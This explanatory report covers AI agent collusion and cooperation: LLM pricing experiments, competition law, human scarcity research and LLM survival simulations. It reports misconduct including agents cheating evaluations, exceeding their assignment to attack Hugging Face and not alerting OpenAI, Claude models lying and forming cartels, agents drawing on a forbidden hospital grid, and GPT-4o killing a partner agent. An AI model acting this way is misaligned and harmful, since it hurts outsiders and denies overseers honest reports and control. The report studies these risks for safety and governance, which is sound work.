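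Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated each program's best reply to its partner. Switching to it would have raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average, so undercutting could have been profitable despite the threat of retaliation, but the programs had never found the right way to do it. Calvano and colleagues had reported much smaller losses, averaging 0.2 per cent in their main experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those losses but describe them as losses from a single step.

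Buyers pay the high price under either explanation, but the explanation affects what a regulator could do. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and switched learning off, four-fifths of the price increase disappeared. Breaking up pairs might therefore lower prices, at least for a while. Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test with learning left on, and profits fell sharply and then partly recovered.

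### Pricing by language models

Language models don't need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next decision. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

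The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated this aim, while the second mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices and profits above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A merchant could easily write either prompt without intending to collude.

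To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, the agent's next price rose by an average of about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Erasing the agent's original notes may account for part of the effect, but the opposite results suggest that the content of the new sentences mattered. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

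Real sellers differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
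| **One with less market data** | 7% |
| **One larger model, one smaller** | 21% |
| **One patient agent, one Q-learning program** | 2–8% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut, and one that cannot see its competitor's prices cannot reliably punish undercutting. Differences in model size did not help buyers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The increase with three sellers is harder to explain, although three sellers took longer to coordinate than two. Collusion by language models is therefore a greater concern in markets with few sellers that use similar agents and see the same data.

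Shopping agents may not protect buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that Affonso found platforms and sellers can each learn strategies that together exploit these agents' biases, without any agreement.

### Competition law

Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, which programs don't make when they learn separately to charge high prices. In the 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues still call this form of algorithmic collusion the most challenging to regulate.

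US authorities have focused on the information firms share and on their responsibility for their software. Keppo and colleagues say the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targets information-sharing that makes coordination easier. Their own result for unequal data supports the case's reasoning. Daniel Glad, a senior department official, said in a 2026 speech that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. His remarks put pressure on companies to examine their agents, but they don't settle whether prices learned without an agreement are illegal.

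Competition law may also discourage the openness that some cooperation mechanisms need. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice that companies should not publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could see this as communication with competitors. Two sellers that let their programs read each other would take that risk. Competition law also limits agreements between AI companies, even when the purpose is safety.

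### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents can also collude against outsiders who have no dealings with them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, about 1,200 agents worked together through a message board they had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. The article draws on reports by OpenAI and two outside research organisations.

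Some of the tasks were so difficult that their designers thought they might be impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached the same conclusion, which appears to have motivated them to cheat. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that many agents recognised that attacking a real company was outside their assignment, but most continued. Some asked others to sacrifice themselves for the group. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

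The agents cooperated successfully within their group, sharing information and appealing to each other to make sacrifices for others. Their cooperation harmed Hugging Face and also OpenAI, whose test no longer measured what it was meant to.

Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, where he is research strategist, Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that testing agents one at a time does not show whether a group will be safe. In this case, agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same, and they used methods others had shared. Copies of a model may also fail together, because whatever causes one to fail is likely to affect the others.

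The incident is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. Anderson also notes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group corrupted its members. He expects such groups to develop more ambitious goals than their members, but this one sought only the answers to its test.

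OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. But training agents to be less cooperative would not necessarily prevent harm, because competitive training has its own dangers. In a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. Developers therefore need to test for both collusion and conflict, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* on governance recommends. The memo also proposes standard identities for agents, continuous monitoring and a system for reporting incidents.

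### Skills that serve both sides

Understanding others and making commitments can help agents deceive and threaten as well as cooperate. An agent can also use persuasion to reassure a hesitant player in a stag hunt or to recruit another agent to an attack. Research that improves these skills could therefore leave people worse off.

One reply is that researchers should favour skills that help more than they harm. Suppose a skill lets two agents move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which gains them 2 in total. If a share *h* of its uses harms outsiders by an amount *H*, the average net gain per use is 2 − *hH*. If *H* is 3, as in the buyers' case, the skill does more good than harm when fewer than two-thirds of its uses harm outsiders. If *H* is 20, the limit is one in ten.

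Some skills look better than others by this standard. The ability to check whether a claim is true helps honest agents and makes lying harder, while persuasion that works regardless of the truth also helps liars. Surrogate goals can reduce the damage from threats that fail. But the reply has limits, since nobody knows *h* or *H* in advance, and a positive average doesn't help the people who are harmed. Even a program as defensive as FairBot, which cooperates only with partners that provably cooperate with it, would let two sellers keep prices high. How much it benefits society depends on where people use it, so developers may need to restrict some uses as well as choose which skills to improve.

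### Loyalty to the principal

A principal may reasonably object if their agent gives things away to strangers. Cooperation causes no conflict when it also benefits the principal, as it does when both travel agents use the database moderately. But an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector leaves its principal with 0, which looks more disloyal than kind.

One possible rule lets an agent accept any agreement that leaves its principal better off than no agreement would. This prevents the worst losses but still allows splits as unequal as the 2.9 and 1.1 in the earlier contract example. A loyal agent should try to do better than that, but if both agents insist on nearly 3, they will fail to agree and get 1 each. Some willingness to concede therefore serves the principal's interests. The principal should decide how much more to concede for fairness, and could set a limit in advance.

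An agent's loyalty to its owner also needs limits that protect outsiders. A pricing agent that earns its owner 2 instead of 1 by keeping prices high is doing what its owner asked, but at the buyers' expense. The owner may not know this is happening. GPT-4 agents kept prices high in experiments by Fish and colleagues, but when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. A merchant who asked the same question could be falsely reassured.

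In the Hugging Face attack, the agents failed their principal as well as outsiders, because they put the group's plan ahead of the task OpenAI had given them. An agent that cooperates well must therefore be able to refuse other agents, including copies of itself.

### Mechanism cards

A platform that introduces contracts or reputation scores could record their side effects in Tewolde's mechanism cards. The idea comes from model cards, in which AI companies describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. A mechanism card for the payment contract between two agents might look like this.

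| Entry | Payment of *t* by an agent that defects alone |
|---|---|
| **Requirements** | A reliable record of each agent's actions; a deposit of at least *t* |
| **Guarantee** | Cooperation is the dominant action if *t* exceeds 1 and the record is always right |
| **Test results** | Language models achieved 84% of the possible gain in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma |
| **Known harms** | Sellers could use it to keep prices high; the agent that proposes the contract may take most of the gain |

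Such a card would help a platform decide where to allow a mechanism. A contract that suits agents sharing a database might be unacceptable for competing sellers. Tewolde expects that no mechanism will be best everywhere and is still studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier.

Platforms could also require documentation of the agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests that this could cover an agent's objectives and training data and, for openly available models, its fine-tuning and prompts. But a regulator reading the prompts in Fish and colleagues' experiment would have found only ordinary instructions to earn a profit. The researchers found the harm by running the agents together and comparing their prices with the competitive level, so the documentation would also need to include test results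 showing how the agents affect people outside the interaction.

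## Scarcity and zero-sum beliefs in people

People decide whether to sign a contract, submit a readable program or hold back a new model. They have little reason to cooperate in these ways if they think a rival's gain must be their own loss, or if they may not survive long enough to benefit. Shortage, fear of shortage and competitive language are easy to confuse, but they change different parts of a game and need different remedies.

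Suppose the two travel companies have been sharing the database peacefully and then stop. Any of these could be the cause:

- *Actual shortage.* The companies are running out of money and may not last the year.
- *A reminder of shortage.* The operator sends a notice about limited capacity, although capacity hasn't changed.
- *A zero-sum belief.* A's managers think every fast answer for B means a slow one for A, whether or not this is true.
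- *A competitive label.* The operator starts calling the daily session a contest, with the same payoffs as before.

A real shortage can end reciprocity even between companies that feel no rivalry. With the report's standard payoffs, repeated dealings sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. If each company has a 70 per cent chance of surviving to the next round, independently of the other, the chance that both survive is only 49 per cent, and each does slightly better by defecting now. A loan might help by raising their chances of survival, which reassurance wouldn't change.

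A reminder leaves the companies' prospects unchanged but may make their managers care less about the future. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9, but a worried manager values each round half as much as the one before. The manager then acts as if δ were 0.45, which is again too low.

A label can change what each side expects of the other. The guilty player in the earlier example (β = 0.5 and no envy) cooperates if they think their partner's chance of cooperating is above 2/3. If the word "contest" lowers that estimate from 0.8 to 0.5, the player defects instead. A selfish player in a single round defects whatever they expect their partner to do.

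### When only the lead counts

A zero-sum belief does the most damage when the people who hold it also want to beat the other side. Suppose each company values an outcome at its own payoff minus the other's. The companies then value the outcomes of the standing game as follows, with A's value first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

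The two valuations add up to zero in every cell, so no outcome is better for both companies than joint defection. Repeating the game can't help, because neither company loses anything if they return to joint defection. A contract with a large enough payment could make cooperation the better action, but neither company gains by signing. The database operator could still impose a fine, but it would have to exceed 3 instead of 1.

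Milder rivalry makes cooperation harder but still possible. If both players give the other's payoff a weight *w*, grim trigger sustains cooperation when δ is at least (1 − 2*w*)/(2 − *w*). This threshold is 0.5 for selfish players (*w* = 0), 0.8 at *w* = −0.5, and 1 at *w* = −1, the case in the table.

Someone can hold a zero-sum belief without wanting to win. A's managers may care only about good service and be wrong about how the database works. They would turn down a contract, as a rival would, because they see no joint gain in it, but a week of response-time data could change their minds. The same data would not persuade managers who want B to do badly.

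### What a name can do

In *The name of the game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group heard a name that suggested community (in English, the Community Game), and the other half heard one that suggested the stock market (the Wall Street Game). Players cooperated more when the name suggested community, and the name affected their choices far more than the people predicting their behaviour had expected. Those predictions, based on the players' reputations, did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

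Several other experiments found similar effects. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites one from 1974 in which people cooperated more in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining". It also describes the proposal that labels mainly change what players expect of each other. In an experiment that supports this, players cooperated more in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game when they chose at the same time, but not when they moved in turn or when only one player controlled her own action. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have increased cooperation in those cases too.

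The effect can also go the other way. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that people contributed more to a common pool when the game was called Wall Street, but the difference disappeared after accounting for players' beliefs. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) found lower contributions when the game had the Community name and its players were called "first movers" and "second movers" instead of "leaders" and "followers". The first movers gave less, and the second movers then gave less too. This paper seems to build on the 2020 one, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports mixed results for labels. An organiser therefore can't count on a friendly name to increase cooperation.

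### Where zero-sum beliefs come from

In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) reviewed research on these beliefs in areas from trade to romantic love. They distinguish a general zero-sum outlook on life from zero-sum beliefs about a particular matter, and someone can hold one without the other. They trace both to threat, real or imagined scarcity, and a lack of careful thought.

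Experiments support each of these causes. Gloomy economic forecasts strengthened people's zero-sum beliefs, and so did comparisons with financially successful people. Americans became less likely to see relations with China as zero-sum after researchers affirmed the US advantage. People were less likely to think companies profit at society's expense when researchers prompted them to consider how firms and customers affect each other over repeated dealings.

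The economists Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and Stantcheva suggest in a working paper that coming from an upwardly mobile family may weaken zero-sum thinking. They also found that people who see trade as zero-sum tend to see immigration and race relations that way. The paper had not passed peer review when Davidai and Tepper cited it.

The consequences of zero-sum beliefs are harder to establish, because researchers have trouble changing these beliefs in an experiment and often rely on correlations. People with a general zero-sum outlook trust others less, for example, but distrust could produce the outlook, or scarcity could produce both. There are fewer experiments, but their results are consistent with the correlations. Zero-sum beliefs about the workplace made people less willing to help colleagues, and zero-sum beliefs about status made them more willing to use dominance and coercion to get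 ahead. In negotiations, people who believe the other side gains at their expense overlook deals that would benefit both sides.

### Shortage and cheating

Elbaek, Mitkidis and colleagues (2021), in *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior*, combined 44 studies of 6,921 people to test whether scarcity makes people cheat, steal or otherwise gain money dishonestly. The overall effect was 0.22 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a random person under scarcity would behave less ethically than a random person without it about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

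They also analysed 21 studies of helpful behaviour, such as donating or contributing to a common pool. Positive numbers in the table mean that scarcity increased the behaviour, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Type of scarcity | Unethical behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Lack of money** | 0.26 (−0.02 to 0.54) | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.29) |
| **Hunger or thirst** | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.61) | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.32) |
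| **Reminders of scarcity** | 0.32 (0.14 to 0.50) | 0.08 (−1.27 to 1.43) |
| **Low social class** | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.18) | – |

Hunger and thirst seem to increase both cheating and helpful behaviour, so more cheating need not mean less generosity. Low social class, which the researchers treat as long-term scarcity, had no detectable effect on cheating. The result for lack of money became statistically significant only after they removed six outlying studies. Both results for reminders rest on three studies each, and the range for helpful behaviour is almost too wide to be informative. The researchers searched for studies of unethical behaviour, so they probably missed some research on helping.

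In one set of experiments in the review, hungry or thirsty people cheated more for a prize that would relieve their need and less for unrelated prizes, which suggests they were trying to meet that need and had not become generally dishonest. But cheating an experimenter differs from defecting against a partner, and field experiments come closer to a social dilemma. Users of a shared forest in Ethiopia overharvested more and cooperated less under scarcity. In Namibia, people exposed to scarce grazing were twice as likely to reduce someone else's income. However, scarcity did not lead rice farmers in Thailand to cheat more.

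### When shortage increases cooperation

*Scarcity and Cooperation* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with Chinese students. The students estimated the number of dots on a screen and gained or lost tokens, and they had to keep at least one token to earn a bonus. One group's balance stayed near one token and the other's near ten. The group with fewer tokens reported more stress and less confidence.

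Between these tasks, the students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 8 yuan to keep or put into a pool, which doubled and went to all four in equal shares, so a contributor got back only half of what they gave. In the first two experiments, about 70 per cent of the other players contributed in one block of rounds (a strong norm) and 30 per cent in the other (a weak norm). The table compares the two groups of students under each norm.

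| Experiment | Strong norm: scarcity | Strong norm: abundance | Weak norm: scarcity | Weak norm: abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (60 students): gave all 8 yuan** | 58% | 39% | 23% | 22% |
| **2 (54 students): average gift** | 4.69 | 2.40 | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| **3 (70 students): average gift** | 5.71 | 4.33 | 3.55 | 3.61 |

Scarcity increased contributions only where the norm was strong. In the first two experiments, both groups were about equally accurate in judging how much others contributed, so the students under scarcity apparently followed the norm more closely.

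The third experiment is harder to interpret because the group's approval took the form of a bonus for contributing, of up to 1 yuan in the strong condition and 0.1 yuan in the weak one. Giving all 8 yuan still cost a student about 3 yuan, but those who felt poor may have responded to the money instead of the approval. The samples were also small, and 153 of the 184 students were women. Luo and colleagues point out that their students were short of tokens but had enough yuan to give, whereas in some studies that found less cooperation, people had to share what they lacked. The result may therefore not apply to companies that are short of money and have to give some up.

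*Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* (Civai, Elbaek and Capraro, 2024) offers a framework for these mixed findings. Scarcity focuses attention on the missing resource and leaves less capacity for careful thought, so people rely more on habits, emotions and social expectations. Whether they cooperate depends partly on whether cooperation would bring back what they lack. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed company cooperated more in a public goods game, while those who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less.

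Most of the studies Civai and colleagues reviewed found that scarcity makes people favour their own group, for example by giving to local charities over international ones. But Thai rice farmers and Guatemalan coffee farmers favoured their own group more in times of plenty. Civai and colleagues suggest that in communities where everyone faces the same lean season, people expect others to return help, so sharing widely benefits them. Where people are less sure what to expect of each other, scarcity may lead them to guard what they have. This explanation fits the existing results, but it was proposed after most of them, so it needs new tests.

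### Is coercion an adaptation to scarcity?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that coercion is an adaptation to scarcity and trust is an adaptation to abundance. People without reserves must avoid gambles that could ruin them, even if they would gain on average, just as a poker player with little money should avoid a high-stakes table. If one person's misbehaviour could kill others, the group has to make everyone behave. People with plenty can survive an occasional betrayal, so they can trust more and benefit in the long run. Ngo thinks people in rich countries still follow instincts suited to a poorer and more dangerous past.

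The stag hunt can make the argument more exact. With the payoffs in the earlier table, a hunter should hunt stag if the probability that the partner will too is above 1/2. Suppose a hunter who comes home with nothing also starves, which lowers the payoff by a further 8. If hunting hare is still a safe alternative, the threshold rises to 0.9, so shortage discourages trust, which fits Ngo's argument. But if a single hare is too little to live on, hunting hare means certain starvation. The threshold then falls to 0.1, so shortage encourages trust.

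A critic of Ngo argued that hunter-gatherers build networks for sharing food and caring for the sick because they face shortages, and that lasting hierarchy and large-scale warfare are more typical of places with a surplus. Ngo replied that this may only show that trust is riskier under scarcity, and that it matters at which level the scarcity exists, since a secure community can belong to a threatened country.

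Some of the evidence supports Ngo, such as the experiments in which people who saw status as zero-sum became more willing to coerce others. Other findings don't fit as well. Punishment is a form of coercion, but Afghan farmers punished unfair behaviour less in the lean season than after the harvest. Davidai and Tepper also found a problem with explaining zero-sum beliefs by the distant past. Barter is closer to how our ancestors traded than buying with money is, yet people are less likely to see barter as one side winning at the other's expense.

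Ngo also applies the argument to AI. He thinks that even if AI endangers civilisation, the people working on the problem need security in their own communities, because fear makes creative research and large-scale coordination harder. Experiments on hungry students and on farmers before a harvest don't test this claim directly.

### When the belief is accurate

Sometimes one side's gain is the other's loss. Only one candidate can win an election, and a rise in rank pushes someone else down. In such cases a zero-sum belief is correct and may be useful. Davidai and Tepper cite a study in which university graduates who saw success at work as zero-sum adapted better to changes in their organisations during a period of rapid economic growth.

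A fight over a fixed prize can still waste resources. Suppose the database operator will give a permit worth 4 to one of the two travel companies, and each can spend 1 on lobbying for it. If both or neither lobby, each has an even chance of winning. If only one lobbies, it wins.

| | B doesn't lobby | B lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't lobby** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A lobbies** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

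These average payoffs are the same as those of the standing prisoner's dilemma. Only one company can have the permit, but both gain if neither lobbies, so they would be wrong to conclude that they have nothing to agree on. Whether outsiders also gain depends on what the companies would have spent the money on. If the companies would have competed for the permit by improving their service, their customers would lose from the agreement.

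## Scarcity and competitive wording in AI agents

Shortage, or talk of it, could change how an AI agent treats others, even though the agent doesn't get hungry. Its prompt could be worded to suggest rivalry, it could face an actual shortage, or its language model could have learned zero-sum attitudes from human writing. Researchers have often tested how wording affects language models and have run a few simulations in which agents face an actual shortage, but they have barely begun to study whether attitudes in training text affect cooperation.

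### Wording, with the payoffs unchanged

Wording affects how often language models cooperate. The evidence comes from studies that vary how friendly or formal a description is, but none of those discussed here tests a scarcity framing.

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences, comparing a business meeting between chief executives with a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. The researchers ran no new tests and read the cooperation rates off charts in an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari, which gave each model each version 300 times. These are the rates for the prisoner's dilemma.

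| Model | Business meeting | Friends seeking a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 9% | 32% |
| **GPT-4** | 0% | 99% |
| **LLaMa-2** | 3% | 91% |

Across all four games in the comparison, the friendly version raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 points because they shrank every difference by 30 per cent to see whether their conclusion would still hold. This is a weak check, since shrinking all the differences by the same proportion cannot reverse any of them. The friendly prompt also mentions a compromise, so a model might cooperate because compromising sounds like its task, not because it is dealing with a friend. All three models are now old.

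In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) varied the relationship between the players more carefully. They had a Llama model write many short stories about allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances, each with the structure of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 per cent of the time, with neutral parties 61 per cent and with enemies 44 per cent. Llama 3.3's cooperation fell less, from 54 to 49 to 40 per cent. The models often recognised the prisoner's dilemma in their written reasoning, but their choices varied just as much when they did.

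The stories gave the payoffs only in words, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model may treat harm to an ally as worse than the same harm to an enemy, in which case the two stories no longer describe the same game. Details unrelated to rivalry also had large effects. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 98 to 37 per cent when stories about allies in fifth-century politics were set in an imaginary world instead of the real one.

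Stating payoffs as numbers can also change what models choose. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes stories, written by a language model and based on simple games. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival country faces the same choice. The paper compares 14 models' choices with and without numerical payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a similar game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. On average, adding the payoffs raised equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered choices that maximised the total payoff by 10.6.

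The averages combine very different results from individual models. The share of choices that maximised the total payoff fell by 15 to 30 percentage points in the GPT-5 family and three other models, barely changed in four models, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium 91 per cent of the time on average.

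One explanation is that numbers make a model focus on its own payoff. Another is that the payoffs cover only the two governments, while the story about weapons also brings to mind civilians and the risk of accidental war. A model that limits weapons in the story may be protecting people who aren't in the payoff table, so its later defection doesn't necessarily mean it has become more selfish towards the other player.

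A scarcity framing would also have to change behaviour more than ordinary rewording does. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models in a game where four players each take up to 30 tokens from a shared resource. The prompt filled in a number in advance, and the researchers varied the sentence that introduced it. With 18 tokens filled in, Llama 3.3 chose 18 with a probability of 99 per cent when told that it could change the value. The probability fell to zero when it was told to select whatever number it preferred, although both sentences left it free to choose.

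Researchers who compare one prompt about shortage with one neutral prompt could easily mistake such a quirk for an effect of scarcity. A better test would state the payoffs of the database game in full and vary only a notice about capacity, with dozens of paraphrases of "capacity is limited" and "capacity is ample". If models consistently cooperated less when told that capacity was limited, the framing itself would be the likely cause.

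### Shortage in the environment

In simulations with real shortage, agents read accurate information about their supplies, and those supplies affect what happens to them. Unlike the learning agents that became aggressive when apples were scarce, the language models in these simulations received no further training, so they could respond only to the situation in their prompts. There is moderate evidence that shortage makes some of these models more willing to harm others, but it comes mainly from small or old models. The evidence on sharing is weaker.

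In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) built a simulation called DECIDE-SIM, in which four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent uses 1 unit of power a turn. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplies hospitals and homes. Agents can also give each other power. Under shortage, all four survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the two conditions with more power, the agents start with enough to survive without taking more.

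In 570 runs with 11 models, power scarcity had a statistically significant effect on how often five of the models used the forbidden grid. One of the five, Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, hardly ever used the grid under any condition, so its change must have been small. The clearest case was Qwen 2.5 72B, whose agents used the grid an average of 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce, out of 52 possible turns. The agents didn't need the grid to survive when power was plentiful, so scarcity strengthened an existing tendency to use it.

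DECIDE-SIM shows that shortage can make some models more likely to harm outsiders. It cannot show whether shortage makes agents less cooperative with one another. The agents almost never gave each other power even when it was plentiful, so sharing could hardly decrease when it was scarce.

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to reduce the harm. They either put moral instructions in the prompt from the start or sent messages to an agent after it acted, about feeling guilty if it had used the grid and satisfied if it had helped others. In a further version, the agent also kept a record of its past guilt. The table shows how often Qwen's agents used the grid per run.

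| Addition to the prompt | Plenty | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 19.7 | 31.3 |
| **Moral instructions** | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| **Messages about guilt and satisfaction** | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| **The same messages and a record of past guilt** | 0.9 | 3.9 |

The instructions nearly stopped the harm when resources were plentiful but left two-thirds of it when they were scarce. A developer who tested this agent only with plentiful resources would have badly overestimated how well the instructions worked. This may not apply to other models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash under scarcity, the instructions worked about as well as the messages, with 8.5 uses of the grid against 8.2. The test covered only these two models, and the paper is a preprint that had not passed peer review.

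*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a harsher simulation with no food. Two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each, and lose 1 unit a turn even if they stand still. An agent can share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 per cent of trials.

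When a different prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. But the percentages in the results are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between five attacks in six trials and one in six about 8 per cent of the time. The killings show that some models will attack under extreme shortage, but there are too few trials to estimate reliably how often they do or how much the wording matters.

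Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tested a milder shortage. Five agents, each running on a different small model, use energy for every word they generate and gain it by answering exam questions, called jobs. An agent that runs out shuts down until another donates energy to it. In one version, the researchers told the agents to maximise their own energy, and in another, the group's total. They ran each version with 12 jobs a day and with six.

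No agent donated energy under the selfish goal, whether there were 12 jobs or six. Halving the jobs also made little difference under the shared goal. The most generous agent donated in 29 per cent of its turns with 12 jobs and 24 per cent with six, while two others donated somewhat more often with six. The goal in the prompt therefore mattered far more than the number of jobs. However, the shortage was mild. Each agent could attempt only one job a day, so six jobs were still enough for all five agents, and they competed mainly for the best-paid ones.

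In a separate test with the full 12 jobs, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in all, and only with the selfish goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotaging a job used up a turn in which the agent could have earned energy. Agents with the selfish goal also more often advised several others to attempt the same job, which would force those agents to split the reward. Hansen and colleagues ran each version only five times, with models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters, and never tested sabotage when jobs were scarce.

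### When pressure increases cooperation

In one case in the same simulation, need led to more sharing. Larger models normally used more energy per word and tended to run out. When Hansen and colleagues removed this extra energy use, no agent ran out and none donated, even with the shared goal. When the extra energy use was in place, agents with the shared goal revived the larger models, sometimes shutting down themselves as a result. These donations may not have served that goal, however. The two larger models earned back less than half of the energy they used, so reviving them probably lowered the group's total.

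Other simulations have also produced mixed results. Hansen and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues found survival pressure could lead a simulated society of language models towards more cooperative social structures. In a debate experiment by Ma and colleagues, competition for survival made agents focus too much on winning and give worse answers.

Rivalry between groups could also encourage cooperation within them, an idea that comes from research on people. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested it in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either as individuals or in two teams of three. In one team version, they played only against the other team, and in the second they also played against their teammates. The table shows how often they cooperated.

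| Model | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi4** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen and Phi4 cooperated most when they played with both rivals and teammates, and they cooperated mainly with their teammates. Playing only with rivals made little difference to Qwen's cooperation and lowered Phi4's. Cogito followed a different pattern, and it did worse on Tonini and Galke's questions about how the game worked. Tonini and Galke ran each version of the game five times per model.

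Rivalry may not explain the increase, because the agents' goal changed along with the teams. Without teams, each agent's stated goal was to get the highest personal score, which rewards beating the others. In the last column, the goal also included getting the highest group score. Two teammates earn 6 points for the group if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent trying to earn points for its group should cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, even if there is no rival team.

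The same problem affects the finding that agents cooperated more in the first round, before they knew whom they faced. In that version, two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unidentified opponent could also help the group. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to give agents the same group goal with and without a competing team.

### Attitudes learned from training text

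Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from people who have lived through shortages or who see trade, politics and work as contests. Models might therefore learn zero-sum beliefs along with grammar and facts. Masumori and Ikegami similarly suggest from their simulation that pretraining gives models habits suited to survival. But they only observed finished models and did not vary the training text, so they cannot identify what caused those habits.

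The best evidence that such an effect is possible comes from training models on text about AI. Some researchers worry that models trained on predictions of harmful AI will learn to behave as predicted, a problem they call *self-fulfilling misalignment*. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. More text about bad behaviour made the models choose harmful actions more often. More text about good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

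Extending this to zero-sum attitudes requires a further step. Text about AI describes how systems like the model behave, whereas a story about two feuding merchants describes people. A model could learn to write convincingly about the merchants without adopting their outlook. Human writing also includes many accounts of neighbours sharing food in a famine, so even if models absorb attitudes to scarcity, it isn't obvious that they would become less cooperative.

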